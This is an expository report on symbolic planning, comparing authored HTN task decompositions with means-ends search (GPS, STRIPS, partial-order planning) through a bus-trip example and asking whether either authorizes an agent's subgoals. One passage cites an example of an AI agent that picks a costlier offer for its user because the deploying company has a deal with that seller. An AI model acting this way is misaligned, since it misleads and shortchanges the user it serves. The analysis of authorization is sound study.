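# Authored task decompositions and means-ends search in symbolic planners: which subgoals are authorized?

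## The question and the planning terms it needs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before acting. Given a description of the world, the actions an agent can take and a desired result, a planner computes a sequence of actions that leads to that result. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Symbolic planners represent the world as statements that are true or false, and almost any plan they produce contains intermediate steps. In one family of systems, a person has written down in advance how to break large tasks into smaller ones. In another, the program works out the steps from what each action needs and what it brings about. Whether a person wrote down a step or the program found it does not necessarily determine whether the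 agent is permitted to take it.

### A trip from Phoenix to San Francisco

Suppose an agent in Phoenix must get to San Francisco. It can board and leave buses and trains, buy tickets for them, or hitchhike. It can also physically ride without a ticket. *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains* (Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava, 1998) uses this trip to explain how a planner could combine authored task decompositions with ordinary search. The example is also simple enough to illustrate each of the basic terms.

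A *state* is the set of statements that hold at one moment. The starting state here contains At(Phx) and Have(money), which lets the agent pay a fare. A *goal* is a condition that the final state has to meet, in this case At(SF). This goal doesn't specify anything else about the final state, such as whether the agent still has a ticket.

An *operator* describes one executable action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects. In the notation of Aiello and Georgievski, an operator *o* is a triple ⟨pre(*o*), add(*o*), del(*o*)⟩. It is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*o*) ⊆ *s*. Applying it adds the statements on the add list to *s* and then removes those on the delete list, which gives the state (*s* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*). Plausible operators for the bus and for hitchhiking look like this, and those for the train follow the same pattern.

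| Operator | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getin(bus, Phx) | At(Phx) | In(bus) | At(Phx) |
| Buyticket(bus) | Have(money) | Have(busticket) | none |
| Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus) | At(SF) | In(bus) |
| Hitchhike(Phx, SF) | At(Phx) | At(SF) | At(Phx) |

The example has no separate action for the ride, so Getout(bus, SF) stands for riding to San Francisco and getting out. For simplicity, buying a ticket does not use up the agent's money.

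A *plan* is a sequence of operators in which each operator is applicable when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In the sequence Getin, Buyticket, Getout, the first operator turns the starting state into {In(bus), Have(money)}, the second adds Have(busticket), and the third leaves {At(SF), Have(money), Have(busticket)}, which contains the goal, At(SF). Getin followed directly by Getout also achieves the goal, because Getout requires only that the agent be in the bus. Hitchhike achieves it on its own. All three sequences are plans by this definition, though most people who set this goal for someone else would object to at least one of them.

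A *subgoal* is a condition or task that an agent takes on in order to achieve another. Suppose a planner's goal is At(SF), and it picks the action Getout(bus, SF) because that would make At(SF) true. The action requires In(bus), which is false at the start, so In(bus) becomes a subgoal. In *means-ends search*, a planner picks an action for its effect and then pursues the action's unmet preconditions.

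### Tasks that a person has already broken down

The other source of subgoals needs two more terms. A *compound task* is a named activity that the agent cannot execute until something breaks it into smaller tasks. The trip has three: Travel, Gobybus and Gobytrain. A *method* is a rule giving one permitted way to do the breaking. Travel has a method that turns it into Gobybus and another that turns it into Gobytrain, while Gobybus has a method that comes down to executable actions:

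```
Gobybus(Phx, SF)
   1. Getin(bus, Phx)
   2. Buyticket(bus)       (requires money)
   3. Getout(bus, SF)
   Stay in the bus from step 1 to step 3.
   Keep the ticket from step 2 to step 3.
```

In this method the agent pays on board. Hitchhike is a valid operator, but it appears in no method for Travel. In the definition of a method, "permitted" means that the planner's rules admit this way of breaking down the task. The definition should leave open whether anybody has permitted it in the everyday sense, because that is the question in dispute.

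Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, define a method in its current textbook form as a name with its parameters, the compound task it applies to, a set of preconditions, and a sequence of subtasks. A compound task can have several methods with different preconditions. In their example, a rescue boat exploring an island's coast uses one method if it has not yet explored any of the coast and another if it has explored part of it.

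A *hierarchical task network (HTN) planner* accepts only plans obtained from the initial task by applying methods. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011), a paper on one widely known HTN planner, describes methods as generally capturing the "standard operating procedures" of a domain. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents rely on written procedures in a broadly similar way, selecting ready-made plans from a library while they act.

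Users usually give an HTN planner a task to perform, such as Travel(Phx, SF), whereas they give a means-ends planner a condition to bring about, such as At(SF). Rizzo and colleagues treat both as goals, following an older distinction between declarative goals, which describe a desired state of the world, and procedural goals, which are procedures to execute. The definition of a subgoal above therefore covers both conditions and tasks. A narrower definition would make the two families hard to compare, because boarding the bus is the condition In(bus) in means-ends search and the task Getin(bus, Phx) in the method.

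No operator in the table has Have(busticket) as a precondition, so a means-ends planner whose only goal is At(SF) would not make the ticket a subgoal, as it would boarding. The ticket is in the agent's plan only because a person wrote it into the method for going by bus.

Terminology varies between papers. Kambhampati and colleagues, for example, call a compound task a "non-primitive action" and a method a "reduction schema". Hierarchical planning has many formalisms, and the abstract of *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) stresses the importance of distinguishing them. Their differences affect some technical results, but not the distinction between written methods and derived preconditions.

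### Designer, user and principal

Suppose the agent is a courier robot that a law firm has rented to carry papers to San Francisco. The *designer*, the person who writes the planner's domain knowledge, is a programmer at the manufacturer who wrote the robot's operators and its bus method some years ago. The *user*, the person who operates the system, is a clerk at the firm who types in the destination. The *principal*, the person or body for whom the agent acts and who assigns its task, is the firm, which wants the papers delivered and pays for the trip. Somebody who programs a robot at home to run their own errands fills all three roles, and many discussions of planning assume that case without saying so.

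The word "principal" comes from the law of agency. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person manifests assent to another acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Under the same text, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". This roughly describes the clerk's position, but it is much less clear that it describes the position of a programmer at another company who has never heard of the firm.

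These terms are borrowed from law when applied to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's commentary, which holds that a computer program cannot at present be a principal or an agent in the common-law sense and is an instrument of the people who use it. Some legal scholars disagree. Kolt avoids the dispute by using agency law to analyze AI agents without asking how courts would apply it to them. This report uses "principal" and "authorization" in the same way for planners.

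The planning literature mostly doesn't distinguish the user from the designer. Kambhampati and colleagues say that methods encode "a user's (domain-writer's) prescriptions" about good plans, which treats the two as one person. Aiello and Georgievski describe planning systems as acting to satisfy their user's goal, whereas Rizzo and colleagues say that the agent's designer typically sets its initial goals. In their architecture, the designer's methods also determine the conditions under which the agent later adopts new goals, such as going back to look for survivors whom waves have knocked off the boat.

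*Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers 1997) comes closer to separating the roles. Myers observed that most planning research aimed at fully automatic planners that satisfy goals a user specifies, while users in many domains also want to influence what kind of solution the planner produces. Myers therefore proposed an HTN-based framework in which the user outlines a partial plan and the system completes it. The users' wish to influence the solution is easiest to understand if someone else wrote the methods.

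Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that an AI agent's objective may come from its developer, its user or operator, or both. They argue that the standard model in computer science considers only the agent and its programmer or user, and so misses parties such as the company that deploys the agent. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but chooses the $450 offer because the deploying company has a deal with that seller. Similarly, if the manufacturer in the San Francisco example had an arrangement with one bus line, its programmer could write a bus method that buys tickets only from that line, without the clerk or the firm knowing. The method would still be a written decomposition, and the planner would still apply it correctly.

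### What the question asks

The designer wrote that going by bus means boarding, buying a ticket and getting out. Did anyone authorize the agent to do those things by writing this? If an agent has only the operators and the goal At(SF), and works out for itself that it should board a bus, does it lack an authorization that the written method would have given it? *Authorization* here means a grant, by the principal or by someone entitled to act for the principal, that permits an act or a subgoal.

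One could argue that the subgoals in an authored decomposition are explicitly authorized and that subgoals found by search are not. This is appealing because somebody chose to write Buyticket into the bus method and to leave Hitchhike out of every method for Travel, while nobody made a comparable decision about the steps that a search finds.

The example is more complicated than that, though, because the same designer who left Hitchhike out of the methods also wrote the operator that makes hitchhiking available. The designer works for the manufacturer, but the trip is the firm's. The firm did ask for the robot to be in San Francisco, which requires some means of getting there.

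Kolt raises the same difficulty about AI agents built on language models. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The example leaves unclear whether the agent is authorized to use any such platform or whether the instruction carries implicit limits. The user has supplied a goal and a budget but no decomposition, so any authority the agent has over its intermediate steps must come from something other than a written method.

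### What planning researchers usually ask instead

Planning researchers had other reasons for caring about methods, including a long-standing interest in efficiency. Barrett and Weld (1994), in *Task-Decomposition via Plan Parsing*, built their planner on the observation that decomposition rules are a convenient way to reduce search. Nau and colleagues report that domain-specific knowledge sometimes reduces solution time from exponential to polynomial. They also report that planners that people can tailor by hand have quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than fully automated planners typically solve.

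SHOP2 also lets a domain author control the search by ordering the alternatives that satisfy a method's precondition, so that the planner explores the promising parts of the search space first. In the trip example, the planner could try the cheapest bus first.

Even the disputes over written methods were about correctness and fair competition, not permission. At the 2000 planning competition, the judges disqualified SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, from two domains. Its developers had made mistakes in the domain descriptions they wrote by hand, which led the planner to incorrect solutions. Aiello and Georgievski add that a dispute followed over whether giving a planner so much knowledge was a form of cheating.

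The field's closest concept to permission is *user intent*, which is what the methods convey about which plans are acceptable, beyond reaching the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues count hitchhiking and ticketless travel as possible but unacceptable ways of reaching San Francisco, because no method for the trip yields them. A plan can fail this test because somebody objects to it or because the designer never wrote a method for it. The test does not distinguish these cases, so "unacceptable" does not necessarily mean "forbidden", though it is easily read that way.

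Researchers who work on AI agents have recently begun to ask about authorization directly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses written step-by-step procedures to train an agent that delegates subtasks to decide which resources a subagent should receive. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that HTN planning and its relatives explain how trusted domain knowledge can structure a plan, but that this does not by itself answer whether a decomposition proposed by an untrusted agent at runtime is authorized. Authorization is thus a further question, and it is mostly outsiders who ask it about planning systems, which were built for other purposes. Kambhampati and colleagues, for example, write that a plan respects user intent, but reading this to mean that the principal has authorized the plan is an interpretation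 that needs an argument.

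## How means-ends search derives subgoals

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS), which uses means-ends search. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gives an early account of it. GPS compares the current state with the goal and selects a difference between them. It then looks in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the current state doesn't meet one of the operator's conditions, GPS makes that condition a subgoal and repeats the procedure on it.

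For the trip from Phoenix to San Francisco, the table might look like this.

| Difference | Operators that reduce it |
|---|---|
| The agent is in the wrong city | Getout(bus, SF), Getout(train, SF), Hitchhike(Phx, SF) |
| The agent is not in the vehicle | Getin(bus, Phx), Getin(train, Phx) |
| The agent has no ticket | Buyticket(bus), Buyticket(train) |

The agent is in the wrong city, so GPS might select Getout(bus, SF). That operator requires the agent to be in the bus, which it isn't, and the table lists Getin(bus, Phx) for this new difference. The agent can board immediately, so the program is done. It never uses the row about tickets because neither the goal nor any operator's condition involves a ticket.

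A person has to fill in the table. If the designer had left Hitchhike out of the top row, GPS would not have hitchhiked to San Francisco, even with the operator available.

### STRIPS

STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) kept the strategy of GPS but did without the table. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) represented the world as a set of logical formulas and used a theorem prover to try to derive the goal from them. If the attempt failed, the unfinished proof served as the difference. An operator was relevant if something on its add list allowed the proof to continue, and its preconditions then became new subgoals. The designer no longer had to state which operators reduced which differences, because the program could work this out from the operators' effects.

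Later researchers simplified the logic to the sets of statements and the three-part operators that describe the trip. A planning problem is then a tuple ⟨*F*, *O*, *I*, *G*⟩, where *F* is a finite set of statements, *O* is a set of operators, *I* ⊆ *F* is the initial state and *G* ⊆ *F* is the goal. A transition function γ gives the result of applying an operator *o* in a state *s*:

γ(*o*, *s*) = (*s* \ del(*o*)) ∪ add(*o*), provided that pre(*o*) ⊆ *s*.

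In this notation, a sequence *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ is a plan if, starting from *s*₀ = *I*, each state *s*ᵢ = γ(*o*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₋₁) is defined and *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ. The problem places no other conditions on the sequence.

This version of γ removes the deleted statements before adding the new ones, as Höller, Behnke and colleagues do in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*. The earlier formula from Aiello and Georgievski adds before deleting. The order matters only if an operator adds and deletes the same statement. For example, Fikes and Nilsson's operator goto(*m*, *n*) deletes the robot's position at *m* and adds its position at *n*. If *m* and *n* are the same place, deleting first leaves the robot where it was, whereas adding first leaves it with no recorded position. The operators for the trip have no such overlap.

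One task Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS was to turn on a light switch that the robot could not reach from the floor. The operator for the switch required the robot to be on a box and the box to be next to the switch. After 113 seconds, STRIPS returned a plan with six steps: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again and turn on the light. The first climb is useless. It is probably in the plan because the search worked on getting the robot onto the box before it worked on pushing the box, which requires the robot to be on the floor. Nobody had written that turning on a light involves climbing off a box. The real robot could not climb boxes or operate switches, but STRIPS planned with operators for both.

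### The trip, worked backwards

The same reasoning is easy to do by hand for the trip if one starts at the end. Let *g* be the set of conditions still to achieve, at first just {At(SF)}. An operator *o* is useful if it adds at least one member of *g* and deletes none. Placing *o* at the front of the plan built so far replaces *g* with

(*g* \ add(*o*)) ∪ pre(*o*),

which is what must hold before *o* if all of *g* is to hold after it. The search stops when the initial state contains everything in *g*.

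| Operator placed at the front | Conditions still to achieve |
|---|---|
| none yet | At(SF) |
| Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus) |
| Getin(bus, Phx) | At(Phx) |

At(Phx) is true at the start, so the plan is to board the bus and get out in San Francisco.

Further means-ends search would never add a ticket. Buyticket(bus) has one effect, Have(busticket), so the search can select it only if Have(busticket) is in *g*. A condition gets into *g* from the goal or from some operator's preconditions, and Have(busticket) appears in neither. By contrast, a program that searched forwards from Phoenix by trying every applicable operator might find the sequence that includes the ticket.

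Hitchhiking takes even less work, since Hitchhike(Phx, SF) replaces At(SF) with At(Phx) in one step. Kambhampati and colleagues count six of the ten actions in their travel domain as able to bring about At(SF), and three of those are the compound tasks. A planner without methods can use only the other three, which are getting out of the bus, getting out of the train and hitchhiking. If it favors short plans, it will choose hitchhiking. Rewording the goal does not always prevent this, because a goal constrains only the final state.

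### Partial-order planners

Working strictly backwards forces the planner to fix the order of the steps as it finds them. A partial-order planner postpones those decisions. It keeps a set of steps, whatever ordering constraints it has needed so far, and a list of open preconditions, which are conditions that some step needs and no step yet supplies. It also keeps *causal links*, each recording that one step supplies a condition that another step needs. The process begins with two dummy steps, Start, whose effects are the initial state, and Finish, whose preconditions are the goal. The planner then repeats the following procedure until the list is empty:

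1. Take an open precondition from the list.
2. Choose a step that adds it, either one already in the plan or a new one, and order it before the step that needs the condition.
3. Record a causal link between the two steps.
4. If the chosen step is new, put its own preconditions on the list.
5. If some other step could delete the linked condition while it is still needed, order that step before or after the link. If neither order is possible, backtrack.

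New subgoals arise in step 4. In the trip, Finish requires At(SF), so the planner adds Getout(bus, SF) and puts that action's precondition, In(bus), on the list. To supply In(bus), it adds Getin(bus, Phx) and puts At(Phx) on the list. Start already supplies At(Phx), so the list is then empty.

Step 5 is not needed here, but it would be if the law firm also wanted its courier robot to post a letter in Phoenix. Posting the letter requires At(Phx), and boarding the bus deletes At(Phx). Boarding cannot come before Start, so the planner places it after posting, although nobody wrote down that order.

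The authored method for going by bus requires staying in the bus and keeping the ticket. These are the same kind of constraint as causal links. A partial-order planner would derive the first without any method, because getting out of the bus requires In(bus), but it could not derive the second.

### What the designer still writes

Means-ends search combines operators into plans that nobody listed in advance, but the designer wrote every operator in *O* and every statement in *F*. Each step in a plan is an instance of one of those operators, and each subgoal consists of those statements. The agent in Phoenix will not fly to San Francisco or steal a car, because it has no operators for doing so.

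In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson responded to researchers who had questioned the value of automatically chaining operators into procedures that a programmer could easily have written by hand. They agreed that a robot should start with a large stock of specialized operators. But they argued that any such stock is finite, so the robot needs a way to combine its operators for tasks just beyond that stock. They did not expect this to work for tasks far beyond it, because the number of combinations would make a solution unlikely.

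The designer also has only loose control over the vocabulary, because people usually write operators as templates with variables that the planner fills in. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of an action for loading a container onto a truck, which has 45 million possible instances when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Nobody looked at each instance and decided that it was sensible.

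A designer can also restrict the search without removing any operators. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) give an example in *PDDL*, the manual for a common language for describing planning problems. In an operator for moving a briefcase, they mark the precondition that the briefcase is at the starting point as "achievable", so a planner may adopt it as a subgoal. They mark the precondition that the starting point and the destination differ as a "filter", so a planner drops the action when the condition fails instead of trying to make it true.

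Ghallab and colleagues also distinguish an action's primary effects from its side effects, and a planner should add an action to a plan only to achieve a primary effect. A designer could mark At(SF) as a side effect of Hitchhike, which would stop the search from selecting Hitchhike for the trip, much as leaving the action out of GPS's table would have done. So the designer can decide whether an unmet precondition becomes a subgoal, even in a planner that has no methods. These annotations are optional, though, and the manual's convention lets planners ignore any they don't recognize.

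### Making the ticket a precondition

A natural reply to all this is that the designer simply forgot a precondition. If passengers need tickets, Getout(bus, SF) should require Have(busticket) as well as In(bus). The backward search then goes differently:

| Operator placed at the front | Conditions still to achieve |
|---|---|
| none yet | At(SF) |
| Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus), Have(busticket) |
| Buyticket(bus) | In(bus), Have(money) |
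| Getin(bus, Phx) | At(Phx), Have(money) |

Both remaining conditions hold at the start, so the plan is to board, buy a ticket and get out. The authored method gives the same plan, but here the search has derived the ticket as a subgoal. The reply succeeds for the bus, and the same change works for the train. Because the plans are the same, one can't tell from a finished plan whether the ticket came from a method or from a precondition.

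The revised operators still allow hitchhiking. An agent with no money can no longer take the bus or the train, so hitchhiking becomes its only plan. To prevent this, the designer would also have to delete the hitchhiking operator or give it a precondition that is never true.

The revised operator also describes buses incorrectly. If somebody steals the robot's ticket and money halfway to San Francisco, the state becomes {In(bus)}, and no operator applies to it. A planner replanning from there would report that San Francisco is unreachable, even though the bus is still taking the robot there. With the original operator, the planner would correctly find that San Francisco is reachable.

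Ghallab and colleagues wanted their language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, but not "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. By advice they mostly meant guidance that helps a planner search, so the distinction does not settle where a rule about paying fares belongs. Their treatment of compound actions comes closer to settling it, because a domain author can write a precondition that applies to an action only within a particular procedure. In their example, a plan clears an area of friendly forces and then shells it. The condition that no friendly unit remains in the area belongs to the procedure, because shelling is physically possible either way. The ticket requirement likewise belongs to the method for going by bus. The drawback is that a planner can use the shelling action outside that procedure, where the condition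 does not apply.

Listing an action's physical preconditions is already hard, and including rules of conduct makes it harder. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) describes how it is difficult or impossible to specify in advance everything that should hold before an action can be executed. A bus can have a flat tire, or the road can be blocked. Fare rules add exceptions, such as free travel for children or on certain days, and these vary between companies and change over time. The courier robot's manufacturer would have to revise its description of buses whenever a bus company revised its fares.

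Mixing the two also makes failure harder to interpret. If the planner finds no plan, a clerk at the law firm cannot tell whether the trip is physically impossible or a rule forbids it. The difference matters for authorization because the firm might be able to waive a rule, but it cannot waive a physical obstacle such as a flat tire.

Some rules cannot become preconditions at all. Suppose the robot collects signatures from three partners, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the firm accepts any order except *a*, *b*, *c*. Höller and colleagues prove that no choice of preconditions and effects for three such actions allows exactly the other five orders, however many extra statements the designer invents. The argument goes as follows:

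- Each action comes first in one of the five orders, so each can be executed in the initial state.
- In *cab*, *b* comes directly after *a*, so *a* does not delete anything that *b* needs. In *acb* and *bca*, *c* comes directly after *a* and *b* respectively, so neither of them deletes anything that *c* needs. The order *abc* is therefore executable.
- Each action also comes last in one of the five orders, so none of them deletes part of the goal. The order *abc* therefore reaches the goal as well.

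The result covers operators whose effects do not depend on the state. A designer could get around it by splitting an action into several versions, such as one for signing first and another for signing later, but this takes the operators further from a plain description of what the robot can do.

### Keeping prohibitions apart from operators

Another option is to leave the operators alone and write the rules separately. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed this for agents that could do damage while following orders, such as a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Their main device is a constraint, dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence. Any instance of *C* that holds in the initial state must still hold after every action. A rule against riding the bus without a ticket could read

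dont-disturb(¬In(bus) ∨ Have(busticket)).

Under this constraint, the agent must never end up on the bus without a ticket. The planner checks each constraint whenever it considers adding a step. The check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of the step's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

Boarding the bus would violate this rule if the agent had no ticket. Weld and Etzioni give the planner several ways to handle a threatened violation. It may add the step anyway if the harmful effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false. It can also achieve something else that keeps the constraint intact, which they call evasion. Otherwise it must reject the step and look for another. Evasion works for the bus, so the planner makes Have(busticket) a subgoal to achieve before boarding and adds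 Buyticket(bus). The search derived this subgoal from a prohibition that somebody had written, and Getout(bus, SF) still requires only that the agent be in the bus.

The constraint doesn't fit the authored method perfectly. In the method, the agent pays on board, so it spends one step on the bus without a ticket. The constraint rejects this order because it requires the agent to buy the ticket before boarding. A rule that passengers must pay by the end of the ride would need a more careful formulation.

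These constraints apply to states, so they cannot prohibit hitchhiking directly. After hitchhiking, the agent is in San Francisco with its money, and nothing in that state records how it got there. To prohibit hitchhiking, the designer would first have to give the operator an effect such as Hitchhiked and then write a constraint against it. With that constraint and the two ticket rules in place, the planner would find no plan for an agent without money. Weld and Etzioni intended this outcome, since their dont-disturb constraints take priority over what a user asks for. The clerk could then remove the constraints and run the planner again. If it found a plan, only the rules had prevented the trip.

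## How task decomposition limits the plans a planner can return

An HTN planner would also find no way for an agent without money to leave Phoenix, even though nobody has given the planner a prohibition. Its methods for Travel lead only to the bus and the train, which both cost money, and it cannot combine operators in any other way. This limit follows from the definition of a solution in HTN planning, which researchers took almost twenty years to write down.

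### From NOAH to the current textbook

*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the approach to NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), which Sacerdoti presented in 1975. Tate's planner Nonlin followed a year later. Part of the motivation was to bring planning closer to operations researchers' techniques for managing projects. A project manager usually starts with a list of jobs and works out how and when to do them, which may help explain why HTN planners start from tasks.

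These early systems had no formal description. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) supplied one, modeled mostly on Nonlin, in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*. They complained that other researchers had formalized only the ideas that fitted STRIPS and had dismissed compound tasks as "mere efficiency hacks". Starting in 1999, the SHOP planners made HTN planning simpler to implement by planning steps in the order the agent will execute them.

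The current textbook is *Acting, Planning, and Learning* by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso. The lecture slides for its HTN chapter, *HTN Representation and Planning* (Nau, 2025), distinguish total-order HTN planning, where each method's subtasks form a fixed sequence, from partial-order HTN planning, where some subtasks may come in any order. A domain expert typically writes the methods (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025, *Learning HTN Methods*), though the textbook also covers ways to learn them automatically.

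### What counts as a solution

A *task network* is a collection of tasks and an ordering on them. It is usually written as a triple ⟨*T*, ≺, α⟩, where *T* is a finite set of labels, ≺ is a partial order on the labels and α assigns a task to each label. Labels are needed to distinguish occurrences of the same task in the ordering, since a network may contain a task twice. A method is a pair (*c*, *tn*), where *c* is a compound task and *tn* is a task network that can replace *c*.

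A *decomposition step* applies a method to one label *t* whose task is *c*. It removes *t* and inserts a copy of *tn* with fresh labels. Every task ordered before *t* must now come before all the inserted tasks, and every task ordered after *t* must come after all of them. The rest of the network does not change.

Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, a proposal for a common input language for hierarchical planners, give a modern definition of a solution. Leaving out an optional goal condition, a task network is a solution if it meets three requirements:

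1. A sequence of decomposition steps leads to it from the initial task network. The planner may add ordering constraints along the way.
2. It contains only actions, with no compound tasks left.
3. The agent can execute its actions from the initial state in at least one order that respects ≺.

STRIPS has nothing like requirement 1.

Erol and colleagues also let a network contain constraints on the state, such as requiring a statement to hold throughout the interval between two tasks. The bus method's rule that the agent must keep the ticket from purchase until arrival is one such constraint.

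### Decomposing the trip

The following procedure is a simplified version of what SHOP does when all subtasks come in a fixed order. It takes the current state *s* and the list *L* of tasks the agent still has to perform.

```
seek-plan(s, L)
1. If L is empty, return the empty plan.
2. Let t be the first task in L, and let R be the rest of L.
3. If t is an action:
4.    if its preconditions do not hold in s, fail;
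5.    otherwise return t followed by seek-plan(γ(t, s), R).
6. If t is a compound task:
7.    choose a method for t whose preconditions hold in s,
      or fail if there is none;
8.    return seek-plan(s, the method's subtasks followed by R).
```

Line 1 ends the planning when no tasks remain. Line 2 always takes the earliest remaining task, so the planner has already computed the state the agent will be in when it reaches that task. If the task is an action, line 4 checks its preconditions, and line 5 makes it the next step of the plan and updates the state with the transition function γ. If the task is compound, lines 7 and 8 replace it with the subtasks of one of its methods, without changing the state. The only real choice is which method to use, in line 7. When the procedure fails, it returns to the most recent choice and tries another method.

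Applied to the trip, with the bus method as the first choice, the procedure goes through these stages:

| State | Tasks still to perform |
|---|---|
| At(Phx), Have(money) | Travel(Phx, SF) |
| At(Phx), Have(money) | Gobybus(Phx, SF) |
| At(Phx), Have(money) | Getin(bus, Phx), Buyticket(bus), Getout(bus, SF) |
| In(bus), Have(money) | Buyticket(bus), Getout(bus, SF) |
| In(bus), Have(money), Have(busticket) | Getout(bus, SF) |
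| At(SF), Have(money), Have(busticket) | none |

The procedure doesn't check the method's constraints about staying in the bus and keeping the ticket. The check is unnecessary because buying a ticket deletes nothing and no other action can come in between.

If the agent has no money, the procedure boards the bus in its simulated plan and fails in line 4 at Buyticket(bus). It goes back to line 7 and tries Gobytrain, which fails at Buyticket(train) for the same reason. Travel has no further methods, so the procedure returns no plan, even though the operator for hitchhiking is applicable the whole time.

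The planner never returns a plan that includes hitchhiking, because Hitchhike never gets onto the list. Only line 5 adds actions to the plan, and it takes them from the list. The list starts as Travel(Phx, SF), line 8 adds only the subtasks of methods, and no method that the planner can reach from Travel contains Hitchhike. The planner also never returns a plan for traveling without a ticket. Getout(bus, SF) gets onto the list only through the bus method, which puts Buyticket(bus) ahead of it. An action leaves the list only by becoming part of the plan, so the purchase always comes before the arrival. The planner can therefore return exactly two plans for this task, one by bus and one by train.

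The planner also can't skip the purchase when it is unnecessary, so a robot that starts with a valid bus ticket will buy another one. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* quotes Robert Goldman's description of such actions as being in the plan "just because I say so".

A designer can avoid the second purchase by using a *goal task*, a condition the agent has to achieve, as a step in a method. Under the semantics of Erol and colleagues, a goal task that is already true requires no action. If the second step of the bus method were to achieve Have(busticket), a robot that already had a ticket would go straight to the next step.

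Goal tasks can also weaken the restriction. Erol and colleagues require the planner to use a method for a goal task whose goal is not yet true, but Nau's outline of the textbook algorithm allows either a method or an action. So if the software turned the clerk's entry into the goal task At(SF) instead of the compound task Travel(Phx, SF), the planner could apparently use Hitchhike.

### Why reaching the goal is not enough

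Erol and colleagues explain the difference between tasks and goals with the example of a house. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it does not perform the task of building one. Building requires steps such as laying the foundation and putting up the walls, and a plan that omits them does not solve the building task, even if the agent ends up with an identical house.

In another of their examples, an agent has to be in New York and could drive there, but has no driver's license. A means-ends planner might make getting a license a subgoal and send the agent to driving lessons first. A user who finds this unacceptable can write the method for driving so that it applies only if the agent already has a license. The planner then checks for the license but never tries to obtain it. The constraint applies only to this method, so the user can still write another method for getting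 to New York that includes the lessons.

Some tasks have no useful goal state. Suppose the robot has to go to San Francisco and come back. Its final location is the same as its initial one, so the empty plan already achieves the goal At(Phx). A STRIPS designer would have to add an effect such as Visited(SF) and include it in the goal. An HTN designer need only list Travel(Phx, SF) followed by Travel(SF, Phx). Höller and colleagues say in *HDDL* that it makes perfect sense to specify no goal. A user who wants one can add a final dummy action with the goal as its precondition.

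Methods can also contain facts that the operators leave out. The survey describes a planner that connects a Blu-ray player to a television. One method plugs the two devices together directly, and another connects them through a third device. The operators describe only which ports are free and which plugs fit. The state doesn't include whether a video signal reaches the television, so the designer relied on the methods to ensure that it does. A plan outside these methods would probably produce no picture. The survey also cites Goldman's example of a medical treatment that people know works, although the reasons would be hard to express as preconditions and effects. An excluded plan may therefore be one that nobody wants or one that wouldn't work, and the planner treats both the same way.

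A plan that the methods exclude may also be one that the designer forgot. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish two kinds of completeness. A planner is complete if its algorithm can return every plan that the methods allow. A set of methods is complete if it covers every desirable plan, which no algorithm can guarantee. If a free shuttle ran from Phoenix to San Francisco and the designer had written an operator for it but no method, even a complete planner would never use it. Kambhampati and colleagues found that checking the methods for such gaps can be tedious, and that papers on applications of HTN planning rarely acknowledged how important this checking is.

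The restriction on plans does not depend on how the planner finds the steps. Kambhampati and colleagues mention an alternative, which they credit to Barrett and Weld, where the planner searches as usual but discards any partial plan that it cannot parse in terms of the compound tasks. For the trip, such a planner might derive the subgoal In(bus) by means-ends search, but it would accept only the plans that the methods allow. So a subgoal found by search may still belong to an authored decomposition.

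Conversely, using only methods may not limit the plans a planner can return. Erol and colleagues show how to translate any STRIPS problem into an HTN problem with a single compound task. For each action, the task has a method that performs the action and then repeats the task. One more method ends the sequence. The task can therefore be decomposed into any executable sequence of actions. If a designer wrote Travel this way, the planner could return a plan for hitchhiking, and every step of that plan would come from a method.

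### Sets of plans as languages

In their 2014 paper *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues proposed using formal language theory to answer questions such as how much more a designer can exclude with methods than with preconditions and effects. They treat each action name as a letter, each plan as a word, and the set of all plans for a problem as a language. The language of the trip has two words of three letters each.

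Computer scientists classify languages by how complicated a device has to be to recognize their words. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize a *regular* language. A *context-free* language can also involve nested structure, such as matching brackets. Recognizing a *context-sensitive* language may require memory proportional to the length of the word. Each class contains the one before it.

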